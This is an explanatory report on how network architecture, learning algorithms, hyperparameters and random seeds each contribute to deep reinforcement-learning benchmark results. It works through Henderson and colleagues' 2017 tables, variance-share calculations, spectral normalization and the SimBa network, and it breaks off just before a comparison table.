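# How much network architecture affects reinforcement-learning benchmark results

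## Algorithms, networks and benchmark scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment (usually a simulator or a game) and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose the actions, to estimate how good they are, or both. Most papers in the field propose a new learning rule and support it with a table of benchmark scores. But each score also depends on the network being trained, a dozen or so other settings, and chance.

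### Return, value, actor and critic

Pendulum swing-up is one of the smallest standard tasks. It is one of the simulated control problems that Tassa, Doron and colleagues introduced in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018). A pole hangs from a motorised hinge, and the agent has to swing it upright and keep it there. The motor has only a sixth of the strength needed to lift the pole from rest at the horizontal, so the agent must first swing the pole back and forth to build up speed. At each step the agent observes three numbers that describe the pole's angle and speed, and it picks one number, the torque. The reward is 1 while the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, lies between 0 and 1,000.

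A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A value function gives the reward that a policy can expect from some state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards it collects from state $s$ onwards, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over chance, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pole that the policy can keep balanced has a value of about 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. If the policy needs another 50 steps to get the pole up, the value is about 60. A close relative, the Q-function, gives the value of taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. (Benchmark tables almost always report the undiscounted return, which is not quite what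 most agents optimise.)

Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes in the pole's angle and speed and outputs a torque. The critic estimates the Q-function, and training adjusts the actor towards torques with higher estimated Q-values.

Nobody can give the critic the right answers, because nobody knows them. In the simplest version, which François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) set out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training moves the critic's estimate towards the target

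$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ the state that followed. The second term comes from the critic itself. This is bootstrapping. Suppose the pole is still swinging low, so $r = 0$, and the critic puts the next state at 60. The target is then 59.4. If the true value of the next state was 40, the target should have been 39.6, and the critic has just learned its own mistake at one more place. The target also shifts whenever the critic's weights do, whereas the labels in ordinary supervised learning stay put. And since a neural network generalizes, an update at one state changes the estimates at others. François-Lavet and colleagues note that errors can spread this way and make learning slow or unstable.

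### The algorithms and benchmarks that recur

DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the Q-function for each of a finite set of actions and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally choosing at random instead, so it has no separate actor. It computes its bootstrapped targets with an older copy of the network to keep them steady, and it trains on random samples from a memory of past experience. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extends this approach to continuous actions such as torques. Its actor outputs a single action, and training adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses stored experience, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out so that the agent keeps exploring.

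TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) train on data that the current policy has just gathered. TRPO puts a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy's action probabilities. PPO approximates that limit by clipping the ratio of new to old probability, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the ratio further does not increase the objective.

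In all of these, the agent normally learns online, collecting its own data as it goes. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of someone else's experience and cannot interact with the environment. The core learning rules are much the same, but an offline agent cannot try an action its critic overrates and learn that it is bad.

The benchmarks also divide into those with continuous actions and those with discrete ones. MuJoCo is a physics engine, and "the MuJoCo tasks" usually means a group of continuous-control tasks with simulated walkers, hoppers and arms in the software library Gym (now Gymnasium). Returns on these tasks are on different scales. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) gives this as one motive for the DeepMind Control Suite, which also runs on MuJoCo but scores nearly every task from 0 to 1,000. The Arcade Learning Environment,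 a set of about 60 Atari games, is the standard benchmark for discrete actions. A full training run takes 200 million frames per game, or roughly 38 days of play at 60 frames a second. A shorter variant, Atari 100k, allows about two hours of play per game.

The usual benchmark for offline learning is D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for locomotion, mazes and robotic manipulation. It depends on unmaintained software. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor library with 338 datasets, including a regenerated D4RL. The regenerated data are not identical to the originals, and some scores differ noticeably between the two.

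### How a table entry comes about

Experimenters have to choose a configuration, which consists of a network and a value for every other setting. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends trying out the candidate configurations, picking one, and then running it afresh to get the result, because the winner among many candidates probably owes part of its score to luck. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns against the common shortcut of reporting the new method on the seeds used for tuning and the older methods on new seeds.

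A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness. Runs of the same configuration with different seeds start from different random weights, and small early differences can grow because the agent's actions determine which data it sees next. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on pendulum swing-up with 100 seeds, and about 30 of the runs failed. Few experimenters have the compute for that many seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs per task were the norm. With a 30% failure rate, three seeds have about a one in three chance of showing no failures and about a one in five chance of showing two or three. Two papers testing the same algorithm with the same network could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well it works.

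The experimenter then evaluates each trained agent by letting it play some episodes and averaging the returns, either at the end of training or at the best checkpoint along the way. In the locomotion results of Younis and colleagues, for example, each entry averages the best checkpoints of three seeds, with ten episodes of evaluation. They warn that such scores are optimistic and should not be compared with final-checkpoint results. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice between maximum and final scores changed results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

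To compare tasks with different scales, researchers then normalize:

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The normalized score is $100 \times (R - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, where $R$ is the agent's return, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a random policy and $R_{\max}$ is the return of a reference. The reference is an expert policy in D4RL and a human player on Atari, where papers often leave out the factor of 100. If random play earns 20 and the expert earns 820, an agent that earns 620 scores 75.

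Normalized scores are comparable only when they use the same reference policy. The expert used for Minari's own Walker2d data earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's expert, so a return that scores 100 in D4RL scores about 67 there. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the policy that generated each dataset as the "expert", so a full score on a dataset from a mediocre policy means only that the agent performs as well as that policy.

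The last step boils many tasks and seeds down to one number. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, or IQM, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Take two tasks with four seeds each, and suppose the eight scores, on a scale where the reference is 1, are

0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 4.6.

The plain mean is 1.0, which matches the reference, but more than half of it comes from a single run. The IQM drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the remaining 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives 0.6. It is less affected by outliers than the mean, and because it still uses half the data, it needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate.

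The IQM also hides failures. Computed over the 100 pendulum runs alone, it would discard 25 of the roughly 30 failed runs before averaging. The confidence interval often reported with an IQM doesn't reveal them, since, as Tanaka and Mahmood stress, it measures how precisely the experimenter knows the average, not how much the runs differ.

### The usual network

For tasks like the pendulum, where the observation is a short list of numbers, the default network is small and plain. It consists of fully connected layers, each of which computes

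$$h = A(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ and $b$ are the weights that training adjusts, and $A$ is a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The width of a layer is the number of entries in $h$. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) lists a typical SAC setup layer by layer: actor and critic each have two hidden layers of 256 units and then an output layer. That makes two layers or three, depending on whether one counts the output. Supervised learning had passed 100 layers in some applications by 2017.

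The default network also varies with the algorithm. According to the *Policy Networks* page of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, the hidden layers have 64 units each for PPO and DQN, 256 each for SAC, and 400 and 300 for DDPG. (For images, the library puts a small convolutional network in front.) On the pendulum, this gives PPO's critic about 4,500 weights and SAC's about 67,000. A comparison of PPO with SAC "at default settings" therefore combines the effect of a different learning rule with that of a critic fifteen times larger, and a results table that lists only the algorithm names can't separate the two.

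### Where the algorithm ends and the architecture begins

Defined narrowly, the algorithm is the learning rule, which specifies the loss to minimize, the data to use, and how the policy changes as a result. The architecture consists of the network's layer types, depth, width, activations, normalization and connections. A hyperparameter is any setting the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate or discount factor. Many authors also count width and depth as hyperparameters.

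Usage in the literature is looser than this. Patterson and colleagues define an algorithm as a process that produces agents, including their initial network weights, so the network is part of the algorithm. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) treats width as a "general hyperparameter" and advises holding it fixed across algorithms. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) comes closest to the narrow definition because it separates the settings for the environment, the learning algorithm and the architecture.

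Even the narrow definition doesn't cut cleanly, because the learning rule dictates part of the network. DQN needs one output per action, while an actor-critic method needs an output for the policy and another for the value. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) deals with this by giving every algorithm the same backbone and a small output head of its own, which is about as close to "the same architecture" as two different algorithms can get. Other choices sit right on the line:

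- Some critics predict a whole distribution of returns where an ordinary critic predicts the average. This takes more outputs and a different loss, and neither makes sense without the other.
- Reward scaling touches neither the network nor the formula for the loss. But dividing all rewards by ten also divides the critic's targets by ten, so the same output layer has to fit numbers of a different size. DQN goes further on Atari and clips every reward to between -1 and 1. As Castro points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), the agent then cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.
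- With an ensemble of critics, the number of networks looks like architecture, while the rule for combining their estimates (taking the lowest, say) belongs to the algorithm. Omi and colleagues vary the number of critics together with layer width, as a way to control for model size.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update. It is a setting of the optimizer, but it tends to arrive in a package with larger networks, as it does in the recent designs SimBa and BRO.

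The distinction between algorithm and architecture determines which factor gets credit for a gain, and later which share of the variance in scores includes it. For example, Omi and colleagues describe ReBRAC, an offline method, as an older algorithm, TD3+BC, plus layer normalization, a deeper critic, a higher discount factor and separate penalties for actor and critic. If algorithms are classified by name, a win for ReBRAC is a win for a new algorithm. Under the narrow definition, which counts only the learning rule as the algorithm, ReBRAC combines two architectural changes, one hyperparameter change and one algorithmic change, and the gain can't be divided among them from the table alone. The same name can also refer to different architectures. Rainbow, a well-known extension of DQN, originally included a "dueling" network that splits into two streams, but Agarwal and colleagues note that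 a popular implementation still called Rainbow omits this and two other components.

Castro, a critic of the field, writes that an algorithm's performance is often due mostly to its hyperparameter settings rather than its mathematical properties. His examples include network architecture, but also a change of optimizer and better tuning in general, so his remark only partly supports the claim that architecture affects results.

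The cleanest way to measure the effect of architecture is to change nothing else. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) does this for a simulated rat, comparing a network modelled on the animal's neural circuits with an ordinary network of two 256-unit layers. Both learned by the same random-search algorithm with the same hyperparameters, and the ordinary network ended up with the lower return, so the difference was due to architecture. When only the ordinary network was switched to PPO, it took longer to train but eventually matched the circuit-based network's return or slightly exceeded it, depending on how the controller drove the joints.

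## What it means for architecture to be the largest source of variation

The claim that architecture matters more than the algorithm can mean at least three things:

- **Main effect:** scores differ more between networks, averaged over algorithms, than between algorithms, averaged over networks.
- **Interaction:** the choice of network changes which algorithm wins.
- **Tuning gain:** a better network adds more to an algorithm's score than the gap between that algorithm and its rivals.

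Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose algorithm A scores 50 with a small network and 90 with a large one, while algorithm B scores 60 and 100. Architecture has the larger main effect (40 points against 10), but B wins with either network. If instead A scores 50 and 70 while B scores 70 and 50, both main effects are zero, but which algorithm wins depends entirely on the network. Now suppose that in the first example the usual network already gives A 88 and B 98, so nobody would use the small one. The main effect of architecture is still large, but tuning the architecture gains only 2 points, while the algorithms are 10 points apart.

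A reader of a results table mostly cares about interaction, because it determines whether the ranking would stay the same with a different network. Someone trying to get one agent working cares more about the tuning gain. The share of variance, which is the statistic people usually quote, measures the main effect.

### Variance shares

Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *EXATUNE*, give the standard definition, which they apply to exhaustive grids of settings for classical machine-learning models. To get the share for one factor, group all the scores by that factor's value, then compare how far the group averages lie from the overall average with how far the individual scores do:

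$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_{g} n_g\,(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_{n} (y_n - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, $\bar{y}_g$ is the average of group $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of scores in that group. The numerator is the between-group sum of squares, and the denominator is the total sum of squares. A share of 0 means all groups have the same average, and a share of 1 means the scores within each group are identical.

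With $a$ algorithms, $b$ networks and one average score $y_{ij}$ for each pairing, the total splits exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y})^2 = \underbrace{b\sum_i(\bar{y}_{i\cdot}-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{algorithm}} + \underbrace{a\sum_j(\bar{y}_{\cdot j}-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y}_{i\cdot}-\bar{y}_{\cdot j}+\bar{y})^2}_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\bar{y}_{i\cdot}$ is the average of algorithm $i$ over the networks and $\bar{y}_{\cdot j}$ the average of network $j$ over the algorithms. The rest is whatever remains after predicting each score from these averages alone. It contains the interaction, but also noise from the seeds.

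### A worked example from 2017

Two tables in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) are an early and much-cited source for the importance of architecture. Henderson and colleagues trained several algorithms on two MuJoCo tasks, Hopper (a one-legged robot that falls easily) and HalfCheetah (a more stable two-legged runner), changing one setting at a time and keeping the others at their defaults. One table compares policy networks and the other compares value networks. Each entry is the average final return of five seeds after 2 million steps.

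The figures below come from the policy-network table and cover TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. ACKTR is an actor-critic method that limits its policy updates much as TRPO does, but with an approximation that needs less computation. Where the table lists several implementations of an algorithm, the figures are for the one in OpenAI's Baselines library. The numbers in brackets are hidden-layer widths, and the ± figures are standard errors.

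| Algorithm | Hopper (400, 300) | Hopper (64, 64) | Hopper (100, 50, 25) | HalfCheetah (400, 300) | HalfCheetah (64, 64) | HalfCheetah (100, 50, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2909 ± 87 | 2828 ± 70 | 2812 ± 88 | −155 ± 188 | 205 ± 256 | 306 ± 261 |
| PPO | 61 ± 33 | 2790 ± 62 | 2592 ± 196 | −1180 ± 444 | 2201 ± 323 | 1314 ± 340 |
| DDPG | 1419 ± 313 | 1632 ± 459 | 2142 ± 436 | 5579 ± 354 | 4198 ± 606 | 5600 ± 601 |
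| ACKTR | 2577 ± 529 | 1608 ± 66 | 2287 ± 946 | 2653 ± 408 | 2691 ± 231 | 2498 ± 112 |

PPO on Hopper is the striking case. It scores 2790 with the small default network and 61 with the large one.

Henderson and colleagues did not compute variance shares, so what follows is an original calculation from their averages. On Hopper, the twelve scores average 2138. The algorithm averages are 2850 (TRPO), 1814 (PPO), 1731 (DDPG) and 2157 (ACKTR), and the network averages, in the order of the columns, are 1742, 2215 and 2458. Putting these into the formula gives 2.33 million for the algorithm, 1.06 million for architecture and 4.34 million for the rest, out of a total of 7.74 million. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

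| Scores included (original calculation) | Algorithm | Architecture | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, policy networks | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Hopper, policy networks, without (400, 300) | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Hopper, value networks | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| HalfCheetah, policy networks | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| HalfCheetah, value networks | 88% | 1% | 11% |

Architecture does not have the largest main effect in any of these cases, because its share of the variation is always smaller than the algorithm's. On HalfCheetah, its share is tiny.

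Nearly all of the strong interaction in the Hopper result (first row) comes from PPO's one failure, a single cell that accounts for 56% of the total sum of squares. Any four-by-three grid in which eleven scores are equal and one is different splits into 27%, 18% and 55%, no matter where the different score sits or how large the difference is. The Hopper split is very close to that. Dropping the large network removes the failure and raises the algorithm's share from 30% to 79%.

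The averages also can't separate interaction from seed noise, because there is only one number per cell, but the printed standard errors allow a rough estimate of the noise. If the effects of algorithm and network were additive, noise of that size should account for about 0.87 million of the rest on Hopper, or a fifth of it, so the PPO failure is probably a real interaction. If the large network is excluded, noise alone should produce more than the 7% attributed to architecture and more than the 14% attributed to the rest. This second noise estimate is shaky, because two thirds of it comes from one very erratic cell, ACKTR's 2287 ± 946. These data therefore give no good evidence that (64, 64) and (100, 50, 25) differ on Hopper.

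TRPO scores highest on Hopper with all three policy networks, and DDPG scores highest on HalfCheetah with all three, but the order below them changes. On Hopper, PPO is second with two of the networks and last with the third. TRPO's first place on Hopper is also uncertain, because it leads PPO by only 38 points with the default network, well within the standard errors. In the value-network table, PPO overtakes TRPO with the (100, 50, 25) network, 2969 to 2812, though this gap is also about the size of the noise.

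How much the tuning gain matters depends on which algorithms one compares. With the default (64, 64) network on Hopper, TRPO and PPO are 38 points apart, DDPG and ACKTR are 24 apart, and the two pairs are more than 1,150 apart. Choosing the best of the three networks for each algorithm gains ACKTR 969 points, DDPG 510, TRPO 81 and PPO nothing. Except for PPO, these gains are larger than the gaps within the pairs, but none is as large as the gap between them. On HalfCheetah only DDPG gains much (about 1,400 points), and it was already first. All these gains are somewhat overstated, because the same five seeds were used both to pick the network and to score it.

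The table has other problems that bear on its use as evidence about architecture:

- **Activations:** the default activation is ReLU for DDPG but tanh for the policies of the other three, so part of what counts as the algorithm's effect may belong to the activation. Switching TRPO's policy from tanh to ReLU raises its HalfCheetah score from 205 to 1045, a larger change than any between network sizes for that algorithm. It still leaves TRPO thousands of points behind DDPG.
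- **Implementations:** with the same default network, TRPO scores 1939 on HalfCheetah in its original code, 834 in the rllab library and 205 in Baselines. For TRPO on this task, the choice of codebase matters much more than the choice among these three networks. With the original code, TRPO also falls behind PPO on Hopper with the default network, 2674 to 2790.
- **Duplicates:** the Hopper figures for Baselines TRPO are identical in the policy-network and value-network tables, standard errors included. Separate runs would hardly produce this, so one row is probably a copying error.
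- **Tuning:** the other settings stayed at their defaults when the network changed. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a large PPO network may need a different learning rate or clipping range, partly because its updates changed the policy far more. PPO's score of 61 measures the large network with settings meant for a small one, and might say little about what PPO with a large network could do.

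Henderson and colleagues conclude that the effects of architecture are inconsistent across algorithms and tasks, and that this shows how interconnected architecture and algorithm are. Their data support this conclusion much better than the claim that architecture is the largest source of variation.

### The share depends on the options

Architecture's share of the variance depends on which networks, algorithms and tasks the experimenter included. In the Hopper scores without the large network, architecture's share is 7% and the algorithm's is 79%. Adding a hypothetical third network with which all four algorithms score 0 would raise architecture's share to 90% and lower the algorithm's to 6%, even though the existing scores would stay the same. Leaving DDPG out of the HalfCheetah policy table raises architecture's share from 2% to 16%, because most of the algorithm's share came from DDPG's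 lead.

Architecture's share of the variation depends on which networks an experimenter includes, and there is no natural list to sample from. An experimenter who includes only networks that people already use will find a small share, while one who samples widths from 4 to 4,096 will probably find a large one. Each result would be correct for the networks sampled. Importance scores computed from large hyperparameter sweeps also depend on the range of settings that researchers include.

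In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) compared SAC with six variants of its critic, plus reference algorithms, over about 27,000 training runs with randomly drawn settings. They warn that widening the search space lowers every method's score and that moving its centre can change how the methods rank. They centred theirs on a configuration tuned for ordinary SAC, which if anything disadvantages the variants.

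The share of variance that architecture explains also depends on how the runs are spread over the options. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two language-model agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. This is supervised learning, so the result can't be carried over to reinforcement learning, but the study reports the same kind of figure. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores across 838 runs in 12 groups, each a combination of a pretrained "backbone" that extracts features from the video and an encoder that processes them over time. When Li drew 10 runs from each of 11 groups, the share fell to 50%.

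Half the variance is a large share, but much of it seems to come from the difference between good and bad backbones. The best one reached an average precision (a score that rewards ranking collisions above non-collisions) of 0.92, while a weak one scored about 0.56 on a dataset where guessing gives about 0.5. Among the 2,039 runs that used the best backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. Backbones also differ in what they learned in pretraining, whereas the networks in Henderson and colleagues' table differ only in shape and size.

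Li repeated the analysis on a second collision dataset and again attributed a high share of the variation to architecture, 75%, but used only 31 runs. The reported test statistics imply that the analysis fitted 16 adjustable quantities for architecture to those 31 scores. With that many, pure noise would be expected to give architecture a share of about 53% (also this report's own calculation). The backbone's effect was statistically significant on this dataset, so architecture probably did matter, but the 75% overstates how much.

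### Variation across configurations and variation across runs

Scores vary across configurations, because some are better than others, and across runs of a single configuration, because of chance. To support the claim that architecture is the largest source of variation, a study has to show that architecture affects scores more than chance does, or at least average out the chance variation over multiple runs.

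Tanaka and Mahmood measured run-to-run variation on its own. They ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 continuous-control tasks, changing nothing but the seed. For each run they took the average return over the whole of training, and then computed the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

$$\text{range} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{M - m} \times 100\%$$

where $P_{95}$ and $P_5$ are the percentiles of the 100 runs, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest returns for the task. A range of 30% means that the middle 90 of 100 identical agents are spread over 30% of the scale.

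On the 21 DeepMind Control Suite tasks where all the algorithms they compared made some progress, the range averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. It was 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for its predecessor TD-MPC, both of which plan with a learned model of the environment. In their supervised-learning experiments, it never exceeded 5%. On one task, where a simulated walker only has to stand up, PPO's returns varied from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000 across runs.

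They use percentiles because the more common standard deviation describes lopsided or two-humped distributions badly, and about two thirds of the distributions they tested were clearly not bell-shaped. Run-to-run variation also affects variance shares computed from averages of five seeds. On pendulum swing-up, one more or one fewer failed PPO run changes a five-seed average by a fifth of a working run's score. Henderson and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in 2017 by splitting ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah, all with the same settings, into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

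Architecture can change the range of results as well as the average. Tanaka and Mahmood added layer normalization, rescaled the last hidden layer's output, or did both, and left all other settings alone. This tended to narrow the range for PPO, but for SAC the range mostly stayed the same or grew. The effect of architecture on the range therefore also depends on the algorithm, which a table of averages would not show.

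In the 160,000 offline runs of Omi and colleagues, results varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outlier configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Kleuker and colleagues found the same tendency in online learning. They split each method's variance into shares for the task, the configuration, the seed and the evaluation episode. When they kept only the best quarter of configurations, the configuration's share shrank and the shares of seed and episode grew. The figures for the best quarter are more relevant to published comparisons, which usually involve tuned agents, because much of the variation across a full sweep comes from configurations that nobody would report.

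Seeds matter less in some settings than in others. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studies offline agents that must reach specified goals, and reports an average variance between seeds of 0.001 to 0.006 on a success rate from 0 to 1. That is a standard deviation of about 3 to 8 percentage points, too small to explain the differences it reports between algorithms. Part of the reason may be that an offline agent learns from the same data whatever its seed.

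To tell an interaction from noise, an experimenter needs the separate scores of repeated runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) illustrates this with a single comparison of networks. An agent must find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world that it sees only in part. One agent had an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, and the other had a plain network without memory. Both learned with the same algorithm on the same 30 seeds, and each trained agent then played every test map several times. With scores for every seed, map and replay, the variance can be split into real differences between seeds, differences between maps, how well particular seeds happen to suit particular maps, and luck during evaluation.

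The LSTM scored 25 percentage points higher. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. But for a cruder yes-or-no measure of whether the agent had learned the task, 76% of the variation between runs came from chance in the evaluation, and detecting a 10-point gap would take about a hundred seeds.

Even a well-measured effect of architecture may have a different cause than it seems to. Episodes in this task end after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time, so knowing how much time has passed helps, and an LSTM can count steps. When Reveron-Fonseca enlarged a memory-free network to the LSTM's size and gave it the step number as an extra input, the network scored within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. Without that input, the extra size made no measurable difference.

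## Experiments that replace the network and keep the algorithm

Training one algorithm with two different networks and comparing the scores measures the tuning gain for that algorithm. Measuring a main effect, which is an average over algorithms, or an interaction requires repeating the test with at least one other algorithm. In continuous control, such tests have produced very large gains, but these are hard to attribute to the network alone because most of the newer networks come with changes to the optimizer, the loss or the rewards.

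### Larger networks and spectral normalization

In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested whether larger networks would help reinforcement learning as they had helped vision and language models. They used 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with camera images as observations. Their main agent was DrQ, a version of SAC that trains on randomly altered copies of the images. Its convolutional network turns the images into features, and two small fully connected networks turn the features into actions and Q-values. Bjorck and colleagues changed only the two small networks and ran ten seeds.

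The replacements were stacks of a block that language models use:

$$x + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

LN is layer normalization, which rescales the entries of $x$ to a fixed mean and variance, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The "$x\,+$" is a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. Layer normalization and residual connections made very deep networks trainable in supervised learning. Here, with four blocks in the critic and two in the actor, scores often fell, and on some tasks the agent learned nothing. Increasing the ordinary network from two hidden layers to four raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

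The fix was spectral normalization, which replaces $Wx$ in each layer by

$$\frac{Wx}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, the largest singular value of $W$, is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. After the division no layer can lengthen its input, so a small change in the action can't cause a huge change in the critic's estimate. This also protects the actor, which learns by following the critic's slope. Bjorck and colleagues applied it to every layer of the blocks except the network's first and last.

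They repeated the test on five tasks with an image-based agent built on DDPG, again with ten seeds:

| Task | Usual network | Larger network | Larger, with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1000 | 11 | 1000 |
| Reacher, easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |

An experimenter who tried only the first two networks would have concluded that large networks don't work in reinforcement learning, and many did.

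Bjorck and colleagues write that the effect of scaling the network "can be larger than the effects of algorithmic innovations". They support this by comparing DrQ with Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated by that model. Their scores, averaged over the 15 tasks for this report, are 641 for DrQ with its usual network, 782 for DrQ with the larger normalized network, and 605 for Dreamer. The larger network raises DrQ's score by 141 points, while DrQ with its usual network scores 36 points higher than Dreamer.

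But the average gap between the algorithms is small partly because wins on some tasks cancel losses on others. DrQ beats Dreamer by 609 points on one task and loses by 258 on another, and the average absolute difference per task is 164 points. By that measure, the algorithm matters slightly more than the network. Dreamer also has its own networks, so the difference between the two agents isn't purely algorithmic. The new network raised DrQ's average score on all 15 tasks, while swapping DrQ for Dreamer raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

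### The SimBa network

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, designed a network for agents that observe lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. It first rescales every entry of the observation by the mean and variance of that entry so far. For the $t$-th observation $o_t$,

$$\delta_t = o_t - \mu_{t-1}, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_t}{t}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{t-1}{t}\left(\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \frac{\delta_t^2}{t}\right)$$

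$$\bar{o}_t = \frac{o_t - \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a joint's speed has averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 4, a reading of 10 enters the network as 2. Without this step, entries that happen to have large units can dominate the rest.

A linear layer then turns $\bar{o}_t$ into a longer vector $x_0$, which passes through $L$ residual blocks and a final layer normalization:

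$$x_{l+1} = x_l + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(x_l)\big), \qquad z = \mathrm{LN}(x_L)$$

Inside each block, $W_1$ expands the vector to four times its length and $W_2$ shrinks it back. One more linear layer turns $z$ into a Q-value or a distribution over actions. The direct path from input to output is linear, so the network can pass information straight through and use the blocks only where they help. Lee and colleagues argue that this favours simple functions, which generalize better.

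The default critic has two blocks of width 512, and the default actor has one block of width 128. In total, the networks have about 4.5 million parameters, while SAC's usual critic has about 67,000 weights on the pendulum task.

The block has the same formula as the one that failed without spectral normalization in Bjorck and colleagues' experiments. SimBa adds input normalization before the block and layer normalization after it, uses a much smaller network for the actor than for the critic, and learns from numerical state data instead of images. So whether this block helps an agent or makes it fail depends heavily on the rest of the setup.

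### What SimBa does for SAC

Lee and colleagues tested the components by training SAC for a million steps, with ten seeds, on the seven dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, often called DMC-Hard. These tasks are difficult mainly because their observations and actions have many entries. The dog has 223 observation entries and 38 action entries, while the pendulum has three and one. Compared with a plain network, residual connections raised the average return by about 50 points, layer normalization by about 150, and all components together by about 550. The networks had nearly the same number of parameters, so network size doesn't explain the differences.

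The 50 and 150 points add up to much less than 550. Either the components reinforce each other, or the input normalization contributes a lot. Taking it out of the complete network does hurt SAC considerably, and ordinary layer normalization or batch normalization of the input is a poor substitute. This matters for the bookkeeping, since many software libraries normalize observations before they reach the network and treat it as preprocessing. Whoever counts it that way will credit less of the 550 points to architecture. (Doing it outside the network also works somewhat less well with stored experience, because the same observation ends up in memory with different values depending on when the agent saw it.)

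In a second test, Lee and colleagues widened the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks. SAC performed worse as plain networks grew and better as SimBa networks grew. The measured effect of architecture therefore depends on network size. A comparison at 17 million parameters makes the plain network look worse than it does at the size people use.

The main result holds despite that objection because SAC at recommended settings is just as far behind. The table gives mean scores from Lee and colleagues' comparison on 51 tasks. The BRO column shows a faster variant of BRO, an agent described below. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model. MyoSuite simulates a hand and arm driven by muscles, and HumanoidBench simulates a full-sized humanoid robot.

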